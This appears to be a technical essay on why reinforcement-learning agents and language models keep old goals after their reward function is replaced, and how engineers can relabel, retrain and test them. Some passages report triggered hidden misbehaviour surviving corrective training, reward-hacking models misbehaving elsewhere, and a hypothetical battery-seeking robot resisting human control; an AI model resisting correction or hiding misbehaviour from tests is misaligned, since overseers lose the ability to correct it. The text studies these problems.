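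Brown and Young saw the pattern behind this result in their agents. When an agent trained on a red diamond before the red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

In the real agents, cross was the most influential feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. With the parameters that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents, the formula gives the following predictions for mazes with a red cross and one other object.

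| Training | Other object | Red cross first | Other object first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | Blue diamond | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | Blue diamond | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Red cross only | Red diamond | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | Red diamond | 36% | 55% | 9% |

These are the model's predictions, not counts from the mazes, and the model sometimes predicts the wrong favourite. They still suggest that the effect can be large. An agent with any of these three training histories would look competent in a maze that contained only the red cross.

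The model also suggests that an old preference should weaken if the old object is present during the new training. Each update then includes a term that lowers the object's value, and this term is larger the more often the agent goes there. In the main experiment, the old object was removed from training along with its reward, so the agents could not learn that it had become worthless. If an engineer changed only the reward function, the old object would remain, and the old preference might fade faster. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, using one network design, so the persistence could also be stronger or weaker in other agents.

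### Avoidance that hides the evidence against itself

An agent may also keep an old preference when it could easily discover that the preference is outdated. Suppose the engineers once penalised the warehouse robot 20 points for entering a certain aisle, but have now removed the penalty. Docking at the charging station earns 10 points and takes two moves through the aisle or four by the detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the aisle is now worth 9 and the detour 7.29. The robot's stored value for the aisle is still 9 − 20 = −11, so it takes the detour. It docks successfully every time and records no error, because the detour's rewards match its predictions.

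In the LoCA tests, the researchers confined the agent to one part of its environment. An agent that avoids a place restricts its own movement in a similar way.

Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied what happens when training continues after a harmful incentive is removed. Prasad first trained PPO agents with seven distortions, named after psychological disorders but intended only as analogies. Six changed the reward, and the seventh made the agent discount later rewards more steeply. Prasad then continued training the most severely affected agents, either with the distortion or without it, in five runs each.

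| Distortion | Behaviour | With the distortion | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for having few threats in view | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for standing on a "drug" tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cost for moving forward | Share of moves that go forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for having threats in view | Choice of the better goal, past lava | 0.00 | 0.20 |
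| Shock on the short route | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Steeper discounting | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The behaviours in the top three rows disappeared. Once the bonuses were gone, checking and standing on the tile earned nothing, so the agents could earn more by doing something else. Agents that stayed near lava often died before reaching the goal, which also reduced their reward.

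The agents that avoided lava mostly kept avoiding it after the penalty for touching it ended. They could choose between a goal at the end of a lava-lined corridor and another at the same distance that was worth only 15 per cent as much. The lesser goal still gave them the reward they expected. An agent that stays away from the lava doesn't discover that the penalty has ended, so it misses this gain too.

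Other behaviours besides avoidance also persisted. Agents that had been penalised for moving recovered only partly. Agents that had learned to take a small, early reward kept taking it after Prasad restored the normal discount factor, although the larger reward was now worth almost twice as much to them. Prasad had changed how these agents weighed delay, not their reward function, but they too had stopped visiting the better option.

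The figure of 0.20 for each kind of avoidance is imprecise. Prasad reports a margin of 0.39 either way, which is exactly what one complete recovery and four complete failures would give. With so few runs, the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent.

Prasad also tried to reverse the avoidance. Rewarding agents for reaching the avoided route failed because they never went there. Penalising the safe route worked much better. Prasad reduced this penalty to zero over training and then tested the agents in the original environment. They chose the route past the lava 93 per cent of the time (averaged over 15 runs) and the route with the former shock 90 per cent of the time (averaged over 10 runs).

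This supports the view that the agents had lacked experience of the routes they avoided. But the treatment may have done slightly more than undo the old training, because ordinary PPO agents that had never faced the penalty chose the route past the lava only 73 per cent of the time.

### Later training with and without old records

An agent that avoids a place collects too little new evidence, but even an agent that collects plenty can learn mostly from the old reward function if it has a large replay buffer. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compared small neural networks trained with and without replay.

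In every round, a network either completed a task or followed a rule of conduct that conflicted with it. There were 144 kinds of situation, and in 60 of them people never rewarded completing the task. The networks trained on human rewards for 20,000 rounds (about 139 per kind), then for 3,000 rounds (about 21 per kind) in a "sandbox" that always rewarded completing the task.

Brennan and colleagues call learning from the human rewards *socialization*, and they want it to last. But if we treat the sandbox as the reward function the engineers now want, a network that still follows the rule has not been redirected.

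Some networks learned to predict which action would earn a reward and chose each action with the predicted probability. Others learned directly to repeat the actions that earned rewards. After each round, every network took four learning steps, each using 64 records. Without replay, all 64 were copies of the newest record. With full replay, the network drew the 64 at random from its whole history, and old records kept their old rewards.

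| Network | Replay | Probability of choosing the task where people never rewarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the rewarded action | None | Above 0.97 after 3.5 sandbox rounds per situation |
| Predicts the rewarded action | Full | 0.12 after 21 |
| Repeats rewarded actions | None | 1.0 after 10 |
| Repeats rewarded actions | Full | 0 after 21 |

With full replay, the old records still outnumbered the new ones by 139 to 21 at the end. The predicting network's predictions reasonably summarised that mixture. Following the rule was still the better choice in most of the records, so training did not push the network that repeated rewarded actions to change.

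Brennan and colleagues compare the predicting network with a learner that simply counts. If it has met a situation m times under the old rewards and n times under the new ones, which always favour the other action, it chooses the newly rewarded action with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + m + n)

For 139 old rounds and 21 new ones, this gives 0.14, close to the network's 0.12.

The formula shows why an early sign of the new behaviour can mislead. After 1,000 rounds under the old reward, the learner needs 1,000 under the new one before it chooses the new action half the time. But it will more likely than not choose that action at least once in the first 37. Engineers who saw this might think the new reward function had redirected the learner, although the learner would still be choosing the old action about 96 per cent of the time.

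The study also ran the two stages in reverse, which is closer to what happens when engineers correct a bad reward function. The networks first spent 2,000 rounds in the sandbox and then 20,000 with human rewards. At the end, the predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time. Without replay, the rate fell below 10 per cent within about 30 rounds. By the counting formula, after 14 sandbox rounds in a situation, it would take almost 1,500 human rounds to bring the rate down to 1 per cent.

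Discarding every old record also has a drawback. In situations where people sometimes reward the task and sometimes the rule, the predicting network without replay never settled on the right proportions, because each new record shifted its prediction towards one or the other. Engineers who can recalculate the old rewards don't have to choose between discarding the records and training on outdated rewards.

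### Have the networks lost the ability to learn?

A network may keep its old behaviour because its ability to learn from new data has declined during training. This decline, called *loss of plasticity*, could look just like a surviving goal.

Brown and Young say their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it. They also mention *gradient starvation*, in which a feature that already solves the task leaves little error from which to learn about other features. This would explain why the agent learned so little about crosses after training on a red diamond, even if its network had lost no plasticity.

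The model of the maze agents supports the simpler explanation. Its ten hidden numbers are just as easy to change in the second stage as in the first, yet old preferences still persist. The real agents also learned their new goals quickly. Some loss of plasticity could still have added to the effect. Measuring it would require comparing how fast trained and untrained agents learn the same goal from the same experience.

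Prasad's agents could still learn, since most of those that had avoided a route took it again after the safe alternative became less rewarding. Prasad also compared the networks' internal responses with those of a healthy agent, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The agents that avoided lava scored 0.87, those that sought threats 0.75 and those that kept checking 0.56. The networks that had changed least resisted correction, which is the opposite of what we would expect if internal damage were the cause. However, the scale measures how far the responses had moved, which may be only weakly related to how easily they could move back.

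The clearest evidence comes from the networks trained with and without replay. Within each run, they started from the same parameters and took the same number of learning steps at the same rate. After 20,000 rounds, the networks without replay changed their behaviour almost at once, so the long training had not made them rigid. The predicting network with full replay changed about as slowly as the counting learner, which has no network that could lose plasticity, so old records are enough to explain the predicting network's slowness.

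### Critic or policy?

Brown and Young's results concern policies. PPO trains an actor and a critic, but only the actor chose moves in the test mazes, and the researchers did not examine the critic's values. The critic might have given the old object a high value, a low value or no consistent value.

Prasad's results also describe only what the policy did, so we can't tell from them whether the critic still expected harm on the feared route, the actor had a strong tendency to turn away, or both. Correcting the critic alone would help only if the actor then had a chance to learn from it. A penalty on the safe route works in all three cases because it changes where the agent goes and what it experiences there.

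Brennan and colleagues tested two kinds of network. The networks that predicted reward resemble critics, because each decision in the experiment ends after one step, so a prediction of reward is also an estimate of value. The others repeated rewarded actions and are policies. Full replay slowed or prevented change in both kinds.

### Language models

Developers of language models often build some persistence into later training on purpose. When they train a language model on a reward model's scores, they commonly add a penalty for moving too far from a *reference policy*, usually an earlier version of the language model. Brennan and colleagues give the best policy under this method for a choice between two actions. In terms of odds, it is

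f / (1 − f) = [ f_ref / (1 − f_ref) ] × exp( γ[ W(old) − W(new) ] )

Here f is the probability of the old behaviour after training, and f_ref is its probability under the reference policy. W is the reward model's score for each behaviour, and γ sets how much the score counts compared with staying close to the reference.

Suppose the reference policy chooses the old behaviour 95 per cent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and the new reward model scores the new behaviour 1 point higher. If γ is 2, the trained model still chooses the old behaviour 72 per cent of the time. If γ is 5, this falls to 11 per cent. More training would not reduce either figure, because each is already the optimum for that value of γ. So if a developer replaces the reward model but keeps a reference policy trained on the old one, the training objective itself preserves some of the old behaviour. If the new reward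 model scores both behaviours equally, the odds stay at 19 to 1.

The formula describes the best policy for the prompts used in training. Behaviour on other prompts depends on how the model generalises, and what it learns on one kind of task can affect its behaviour on very different ones. Brennan and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. Correcting such a model in ordinary conversation would not show that it behaves well in agentic work, where it uses tools to carry out a long task.

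Corrective training can also make the old behaviour harder to find. Brown and Young cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who report that common interventions can leave a model with broad misbehaviour that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. The model might then pass every test that lacks the trigger, much as a maze agent looks redirected until its old goal comes into view.

The experiments on mazes and replay support this concern only by analogy. Brennan and colleagues say their small networks do not establish how deployed language models learn, and they propose a separate experiment to find out. That experiment would need a comparison model that never had the old training, because odd behaviour on unfamiliar prompts can also come from poor generalisation. For example, when their networks that repeated rewarded actions learned only from human rewards, they had no earlier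 goal to return to. These networks followed the rule every time within the range of stakes they had trained on, but broke it in 69 to 83 per cent of cases when the task was worth twice as much as any they had seen.

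## How much control does the separate cost module give in LeCun's proposed architecture?

The maze agents' old goals were part of a trained policy, so engineers could not simply remove them. An agent that holds its objective in a separate module might be easier to redirect. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, described such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that proposes a design but does not present a working system.

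### The modules

LeCun uses costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better and a reward of 10 becomes a cost of −10. The *intrinsic cost* module, which training never changes, serves as the reward function. It takes a state of the world and returns a number for how bad that state is right now. For a robot, the number might rise with overheating, physical strain or a low battery.

Beside it sits a critic, which predicts intrinsic costs still to come. It learns from a memory that stores past states, their times and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, the critic takes a state from time τ, looks up the intrinsic cost a little later, at time τ + δ, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error

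‖IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ)‖²

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic. Each consists of several terms, and the agent adds them all up:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

A module called the *configurator* sets the weights u and v. It also chooses subgoals and adjusts the rest of the agent to the task.

The agent can choose its actions in two ways, one of which is planning. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up the cost C over them. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total. The agent carries out the first action or two and plans again.

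When the agent reacts, a policy picks an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost module. The policy learns by imitating the agent's plans. Reacting takes much less computation than planning. Because the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one task at a time, but it can run several reactive policies at once.

### Which parts still carry the old cost?

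LeCun wants neither learning nor even "external modifications" to change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. Replacing it would therefore mean building a new version of the agent. Suppose the designers replace the intrinsic cost but keep every other part.

After the intrinsic cost is replaced, the planner scores imagined states with the new cost from its first plan, but it also adds the critic's predictions, which still reflect the old cost. A stale value at the end of a plan can mislead any planner, though a long enough plan compensates for the error. A longer plan may not help in LeCun's basic formula, because the formula adds the critic's prediction at every imagined state, not only the last.

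Suppose the warehouse robot has this design. Turning left takes it to the aisle, then the rack, then a parcel. Turning right takes it to the approach, then the charging station. The cost was −10 for a parcel and −1 for docking, and the designers have swapped the two. The critic predicts the total remaining cost of the trip, with a discount factor of 0.9, and every weight is 1.

| Turn | New intrinsic cost | Added by the stale critic | Total |
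|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −9 in the aisle, −10 at the rack | −20 |
| Right | −10 | −1 on the approach | −11 |

The robot turns left, even though its plans reach both outcomes and its world model and intrinsic cost are correct. With a retrained critic, the totals would be −2.9 for left and −20 for right.

Because the terms are separate, the configurator can fix this quickly by setting the critic's weight to zero. The totals then become −1 and −10, and the robot turns right at once. But LeCun included the critic so that the agent could anticipate distant outcomes without simulating every step. With the critic switched off, the robot can consider only the outcomes its world model simulates.

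Retraining the critic on the new intrinsic cost might not remove every old preference either. In LeCun's design, the agent can also watch experts, infer their objectives and store them in the critic. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) similarly attribute changes in the critic to culture, norms and other people. A new intrinsic cost would not by itself correct preferences learned in these ways.

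The memory is easier to repair. It holds old costs for states the agent has visited or only imagined, and a critic trained on them would relearn the old objective. But the intrinsic cost depends only on the state, which the memory also stores, so the designers can recalculate it. The memory also keeps some of the critic's past predictions for later training, and the designers would have to discard or recompute those separately.

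Replacing the cost leaves the reactive policy unchanged, because the policy learned from plans made under the old cost and doesn't consult the cost module when it acts. Planning under the new cost gives the agent better examples to imitate, but these may be slow to arrive for a well-practised skill, which the agent performs without planning. The old policy can also affect planning, because LeCun lets it supply the initial plan. An actor that improves this plan in small steps may settle on the best plan close to it.

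The old cost may have shaped even the parts of the agent that only describe the world. A training signal can pass from the cost back through the world model and the perception module, and the configurator primes perception to extract information relevant to the current task. As with MuZero, the agent's internal states may therefore lack details needed only to compute the new cost.

The configurator could be out of date too. If it has learned that going to the rack is a useful subgoal, it may keep setting that subgoal. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to choose subgoals.

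### Is the design steerable?

LeCun has presented this architecture as a route to AI that people can control. His paper argues that giving an agent an objective is simpler than programming its behaviour, and more robust because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change. Some of the fixed terms could act as guardrails. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violating hard-coded behavioural constraints as an example of an intrinsic cost. LeCun would let the configurator adjust the weights of the intrinsic terms only in simple ways, since more complex changes could make the guardrails hard to control.

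*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* adds that if people can read the world model's predictions, they could inspect a plan before the agent acts on it and block it if it includes a catastrophic state. According to the essay, people could change the agent's motives only through the configurator. If the configurator can change only the weights, people could rebalance the existing drives but not add a new one, much as new weights on successor features cannot reward something that no feature records.

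Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the proposal doesn't say what to put in the intrinsic cost, which he considers the hardest part. He argues that some of the drives LeCun mentions would work against human control. A robot that avoids "hunger", meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it.

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes doubts anyone knows how to write these down. He imagines paying people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network to predict their ratings, and using that network as part of the intrinsic cost. An agent could then score extremely well by keeping people on a heroin drip while they thanked it. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves this problem first.

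Byrnes worries mainly about choosing the intrinsic cost, a problem that would remain even if every module followed that cost perfectly. Stale parts are a narrower problem. They can misdirect the agent even when the new intrinsic cost is exactly what the designers want, so solving the problem Byrnes raises would not fix them.

One of his arguments applies to both problems. The critic has to judge plans unlike anything in the agent's past, and the planner searches for plans the critic rates as low-cost, so it will tend to find ones the critic has wrongly rated that way. A fully retrained critic can make such mistakes too, and replacing the cost probably makes them more common at first, because the new cost sends the agent towards states it had little reason to visit before.

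### How fixed is the fixed part?

In a reply to Byrnes, one commenter noted that the intrinsic cost would take as input the agent's internal representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this representation keeps changing as the agent learns, and he didn't see how a fixed function could keep evaluating it correctly. Orsula and colleagues suspected this kind of mismatch in their simulated robots, whose frozen reward predictors seemed to lose accuracy as the movement model changed.

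Another reply is that fixed and trainable parts differ only in how fast they change. On this view, even an "immutable" intrinsic cost learns, but only when engineers release new versions. The designers could also slow the world model's learning so that the critic, the tools for inspecting the agent and people's understanding of it can keep up.

The critic's estimates become less stale if the intrinsic cost changes gradually. Suppose the critic corrects a tenth of its error at each update. If the intrinsic cost of a state changes by 9 all at once, the critic is initially wrong by 9. If the designers spread the same change evenly over 90 updates, the critic is never wrong by more than 1, but throughout the transition the agent is minimising a cost that the designers no longer want.

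Besides changing at different speeds, the three components change for different reasons. The intrinsic cost changes when engineers rewrite it, the critic when it trains on new costs, and the reactive policy when the agent makes new plans. However fast the policy can learn, it will stay out of date in situations where the agent never plans.

The same writer proposed an extra module to record how much the agent's social and self-interested drives usually contribute to its plans. An unusual balance would prompt the agent to plan again or reconfigure itself. The writer concedes that the module could fail or the agent could tamper with it. Its record of the usual balance would also be out of date after a change of intrinsic cost.

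Byrnes sees an advantage in separate modules because people know where each part is stored, what it does and how training updates it. A commenter replied that the modules' labels could mislead, because the actor's values might not match the critic's output and goals could end up in the world model unless designers actively prevented it. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises a similar doubt, that the world model or the configurator may learn its own policy if the modules are trained together.

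After a reward swap, engineers who know which network is the critic can retrain it or switch it off, which they couldn't do with a goal encoded at some unknown place in a single policy. But they still can't be sure that the old cost affected only the critic.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

More recent systems avoid many of these problems by leaving out the parts that go stale. Meta's V-JEPA 2 model uses the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), as does the world model in LeCun's proposal. A JEPA model predicts a compressed representation of what comes next instead of every pixel.

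*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that controls a robot arm. Its action model learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards and no labels to show what the robot was trying to do. To set a task, an operator gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and the robot looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T) − z_g‖₁

Here P is the representation that the world model predicts after T actions, and z_g is the representation of the goal picture. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of P and z_g. The planner draws random sequences of actions, keeps the best, draws new sequences around those, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

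This system has no critic, no store of past costs and no reactive policy, so nothing carries over from earlier goals and a new goal picture takes effect the next time the robot plans. *VJEPA* (2026) reviews other JEPA planners, which also search for actions that minimise the distance to a goal.

The drawback is that a single picture can guide the robot only through short tasks. With one picture, the robot could move its hand to within 4 cm of a given position. To pick up an object and put it somewhere else, it also received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination. It worked towards the three pictures in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. With only the final picture, the robot could go wrong, because moving an empty hand to the destination may make the scene look more like the picture than reaching for the object does.

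With this help, the robot succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box, and it needed about 16 seconds to plan each action. People supplied the intermediate pictures, a job LeCun's design gives to the configurator. The formula also scores only the predicted end state, so an operator can't use it to request a gentle or careful route.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, tried to extend this reach. LeCun is one of the authors. They note that the distance to the goal can have many local minima, which are points where every small change to the plan makes it look worse even though a much better plan exists. They therefore trained the representation so that distance reflects how many steps the agent needs:

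V(s,g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖

E turns a state into its representation, and V is the value of state s when the goal is g, with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal is reached. The best version replaced the ordinary distance with one that can depend on direction, since getting from one place to another may be harder than getting back.

In a room divided by a wall with a door, this version reached the goal in 71 per cent of trials when the agent took small steps, compared with 55 per cent for a standard JEPA planner. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, success rose from 54 to 63 per cent, but that difference is only about seven mazes out of 80 and could easily be due to chance.

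The learned values were less reliable far from the goal. Destrade and colleagues say this is because the training data contain few examples of any particular pair of distant states, and because discounting makes distant values almost equal. With a discount factor of 0.95, moving one step closer improves the value by 0.63 from ten steps away but by only 0.006 from a hundred, so a small error can hide the right direction. They suggest adding higher levels of representation that cover longer stretches, an idea that also appears in LeCun's 2022 paper.

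Their method brings back a learned value, but this value takes the goal as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy does, so a new goal of a familiar kind doesn't make it stale. A new kind of cost still would. For example, if the designers also wanted the agent to keep off wet floors, some of its learned distances would be wrong because they count only steps.

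## How can a reward swap be carried through to every learned part, and tested?

Unlike Meta's robot arm, most agents have a critic, a trained policy or a store of past rewards, and engineers who replace the reward function have to update every such part. The order matters because the critic learns from stored rewards, the policy learns from the critic, and new experience comes only from places the policy visits. The procedure has four steps:

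1. Recompute the reward of every stored experience.
2. Re-estimate the critic from the corrected data.
3. Retrain the policy, or reset it and train it afresh.
4. Gather new experience where the old policy never went, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

### Recompute the stored rewards

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made the first step a routine part of training. Its agents learn from a teacher who compares pairs of short clips of their behaviour. A network turns these comparisons into a reward function, which changes whenever the teacher adds more. Each time it changes, the program recomputes the reward of every experience in the replay buffer.

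To measure the effect, they trained a simulated four-legged walker with and without this relabelling, using 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher and ten runs of each version. They report a significant improvement from relabelling, but show it only in learning curves and give no numbers. The teacher supplied 70 comparisons at a time, so the reward function changed about 20 times. Most of these changes were probably much smaller than swapping the rewards for parcels and docking.

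Relabelling can also reveal gains that a greedy agent would miss. When the reward for option B rose from 2 to 8, an agent that always chose A never observed the change. If its buffer holds even one old record of B, relabelling changes the reward in that record to 8. Four updates from that record then raise B's stored value above A's, without the agent trying B again.

The engineers must be able to compute the new reward from the data in the buffer. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it relabels old experience with new goals. Suppose the engineers want the robot to handle parcels gently, but the buffer records only the robot's position, load and battery level. They could record some new trips with a force sensor and train a network to estimate the missing measurements, but the network's errors would then affect the whole buffer.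 Otherwise, they can use the old entries only to train a world model.

Some buffers also store estimates that depend on the old reward. *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) stores a critic's estimate of each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. It computes the policy from the average of these estimates, giving old and new ones equal weight. Suppose the buffer covers the last ten rounds of training, and the swap changes the advantage of turning left from +1 to −1. If the engineers corrected only the rewards, the average would still favour turning left after four new rounds and would reach zero after five. They would also have to recompute the stored advantages once the critic was correct.

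Agents built on language models may also keep written notes and scripts. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the direction of the controls reversed between levels. All three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 kept using the fourth level's direction in the fifth. The agents had written the direction into their scripts as a fixed number, and when they repaired a script, they made the number an adjustable setting. The game changed the controls rather than the reward, but a note such as "go to the rack first" could outlast a reward swap in the same way.

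### Correct the critic before the policy

Once the rewards are right, engineers should let the critic relearn its values from the buffer before they train the policy. In the earlier example, an actor with a stale critic needed 60 trials to go from odds of 19 to 1 in favour of A to even odds. If the critic already has the correct values of 1 and 2, each trial multiplies those odds by exp(−0.1), and the actor reaches even odds in 30 trials.

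*EVPO* (2026) reports that training the critic alone for 200 steps before the first policy update improved PPO's results in two puzzle games. The critic was new and inaccurate, not stale, and the paper attributes the improvement to removing noise that the critic would have added. PPO has no replay buffer to relabel, but after a swap engineers can still train the critic first by holding the policy fixed while the critic learns from new rewards.

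One round of corrections is rarely enough, because most critics estimate the reward that the *current* policy will earn. When the policy changes, the correct values change again, as in the task with the apple and the bell, so engineers have to alternate between the second and third steps.

The critic may also be badly wrong about actions missing from the data. *CoupVisor* (2026) describes this as the characteristic failure of learning from a fixed set of records, where the policy proposes actions that the records don't cover. The critic's network still assigns each of these actions a value, but there is no record to correct it. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. If the critic bootstraps from an error of this size at every step, the accumulated error can reach about 14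 with a discount factor of 0.9.

An agent that acts on such an estimate soon gets data that shows the error, but one that only replays old records does not. Engineers can restrict the policy to actions that appear often in the data, but after a reward swap this restriction pulls the policy back towards the old behaviour.

Peng and colleagues give a condition for old data to be broad enough for their method. Their bounds on the loss require that the policies that filled the buffer gave every action some chance of being chosen in every state the comparison policy would visit. After a reward swap, the relevant comparison policy is the best one under the new reward, which may visit states the old policy avoided.

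A large buffer can still have gaps. A million recorded moves, at 20 moves per trip, cover 50,000 trips. If the new goal lies three unusual moves off the robot's path, as it did for the earlier agent, and the robot makes each of those moves 5 per cent of the time, it reaches the goal once in 8,000 trips. The buffer then holds about six visits to the goal. If the robot makes each move only 1 per cent of the time, the buffer most likely holds none.

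### Reset the policy or continue from the old weights?

Engineers can keep training the old policy against the corrected critic or replace it with an untrained one, and they have the same choice for the critic's network. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares continuing with resetting on sequences of tasks. Its score is 0 for an agent that does as well over the whole of training as one that resets before each task, and 1 for an agent that performs perfectly from the start. If the resetting agent's average success rate is 0.6, a score of 0.2 means an average of 0.68.

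| Tasks | Continuing from the old weights | Testing several starting points and using the best |
|---|---|---|
| MinAtar, three simplified video games | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Versions of the Atari game Freeway | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Versions of the Atari game Space Invaders | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Meta-World, tasks for a simulated robot arm | −0.27 | 0.02 and 0.00 (two variants) |

Continuing helped in the games but hurt performance on the robot arm. Sun and colleagues suggest it helped most on Atari because the versions of each game have similar dynamics and objectives.

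The method in the last column briefly tests the latest policy, an untrained policy, and a policy that combines lessons from all earlier tasks. It avoided the loss on the robot arm, but such a test could mislead engineers after a reward swap. In the LoCA task, an old policy that collects the reduced reward of 1 at T1 would outscore an untrained policy that seldom reaches either goal, even if the untrained policy would learn the route to T2 sooner.

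Resetting did even better on the robot arm in an earlier study, *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024). Agents reached a success rate of about 0.8 on a task called push-wall when they learned it from scratch, but failed completely if they had first learned one called sweep-into. On a sequence chosen because its tasks interfere strongly, continuing training without a reset lowered the success rate by 0.50 for soft actor-critic and 0.62 for PPO, compared with learning each task from scratch. Resetting the actor and critic reduced the difference to nearly zero.

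Methods designed to restore a network's general ability to learn did not remove this interference. In one test, even a newly reset network performed poorly when it took the old network's features as an extra input. Ahn and colleagues kept the earlier skills by copying each finished policy into a separate network before the reset. After a reward swap, engineers could use such a copy to restore the old behaviour, but should not let it control the retrained robot.

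In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) found more benefit in keeping old weights. They kept or replaced each part of soft actor-critic agents separately on 100 pairs of robot-arm tasks. On the same scale as in the table, keeping only the critic's weights scored 0.20, keeping only the actor's scored 0.06, and keeping both scored 0.27.

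These agents started each task with new output layers, the last layers of their networks. When the critic kept its old output layer too, its old weights did harm in 19 pairs, up from 5. Keeping the actor's old output layer helped. When the researchers froze the rest of the critic and trained only its output layer, the results were worse than training from scratch in all 100 pairs. An old critic can therefore be a good starting point, provided that all of it can change.

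The studies probably disagree partly because they used different tasks and procedures. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found three tasks that became harder after training on almost any other task. It suggests that emptying the replay buffer and starting with new output layers may have caused this, because the agent then learned at first from nearly random behaviour. Keeping a relabelled buffer would avoid at least the first of these possible causes.

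Most of these experiments also changed more than the reward. Lee and colleagues changed only the reward when they switched their simulated runner from forward to backward, but they kept the old weights in every run, so their results can't be compared with a reset. Because a reward swap leaves the environment unchanged, the old network's knowledge should stay more useful than it did in the robot-arm tasks. But the swap can also reverse the best action in the situations the agent has practised most, so engineers would have to try both keeping the old weights and resetting them.

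For language models, the evidence favours restarting from an earlier version. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in which developers repeatedly renew the reward model. Restarting each time from the language model as it was before any reward training gave better results than continuing from the latest policy. The continued policies had to recover from *overoptimisation*, which means raising the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. Their output also became less varied, which the paper links to poor scores in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting a language model this way loses far less than resetting a robot to random weights, because the restarted model can already write fluent text.

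A robot that restarts from random weights may lose its ability to steer along with its old destination. *AltNet* (2025) notes that performance can drop sharply after a reset even when the networks in a group are reset one at a time, because the untrained network may still act. Engineers can reduce this drop by training the new policy on the relabelled buffer before it controls the robot. They can also keep the world model, as Keller and colleagues did when they gave their agents new actors and critics.

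Several methods fall between resetting a network and continuing to train it. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses *soft resets*, which move a network's weights part of the way towards new random values, and applies them only to the parts whose objective keeps changing. After a reward swap, those parts would be the critic and the policy. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a new, partly frozen network to copy the old policy. This restores the policy's ability to learn but also copies its old preferences.

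*FIRE* (2026) describes plasticity injection, which likewise makes a network easier to train without correcting its stale values. It freezes the old output layers and adds two identical new ones, one trainable and one fixed. The fixed layer's output is subtracted from the trainable layer's, so the two cancel at first. If the stale value for turning left is 8.1 and both new layers output 0.3, the total is 8.1 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 8.1, and it stays there until training changes the trainable layer.

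### Visit the places missing from the data

To fill gaps in the old data, engineers can start some of the robot's trips in places it used to avoid, or temporarily reward it for going there. They can find these places by counting the records near each outcome that the new reward function values highly. Only this step requires the robot to act, so it is the only one in which mistakes can damage parcels or the robot.

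Random moves are often a slow way to reach such places. Wołczyk and colleagues tried all the agent's earlier policies at the start of each new task and used the best one to collect the first experience. Combined with a method that preserved old skills, this scored 0.54 on the scale in the table, compared with 0.18 for the best earlier method on their benchmark. After a reward swap, the most recent policy may explore poorly because it takes the agent to the old reward, but a policy for an older task might bring it closer to the new one.

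New experience from one place can also push out useful records of other places, but the buffer with local forgetting prevents this. The engineers have to update the critic and policy again as new data arrive, because the values learned from the old records may have depended on guesses about places the robot had never visited.

### A devaluation test for the retrained agent

A test based on the outcome devaluation experiment checks whether the agent follows the new reward function without receiving any rewards. This is stricter than looking for a rising score under the new reward function, because the score can rise before the swap has reached every part of the agent.

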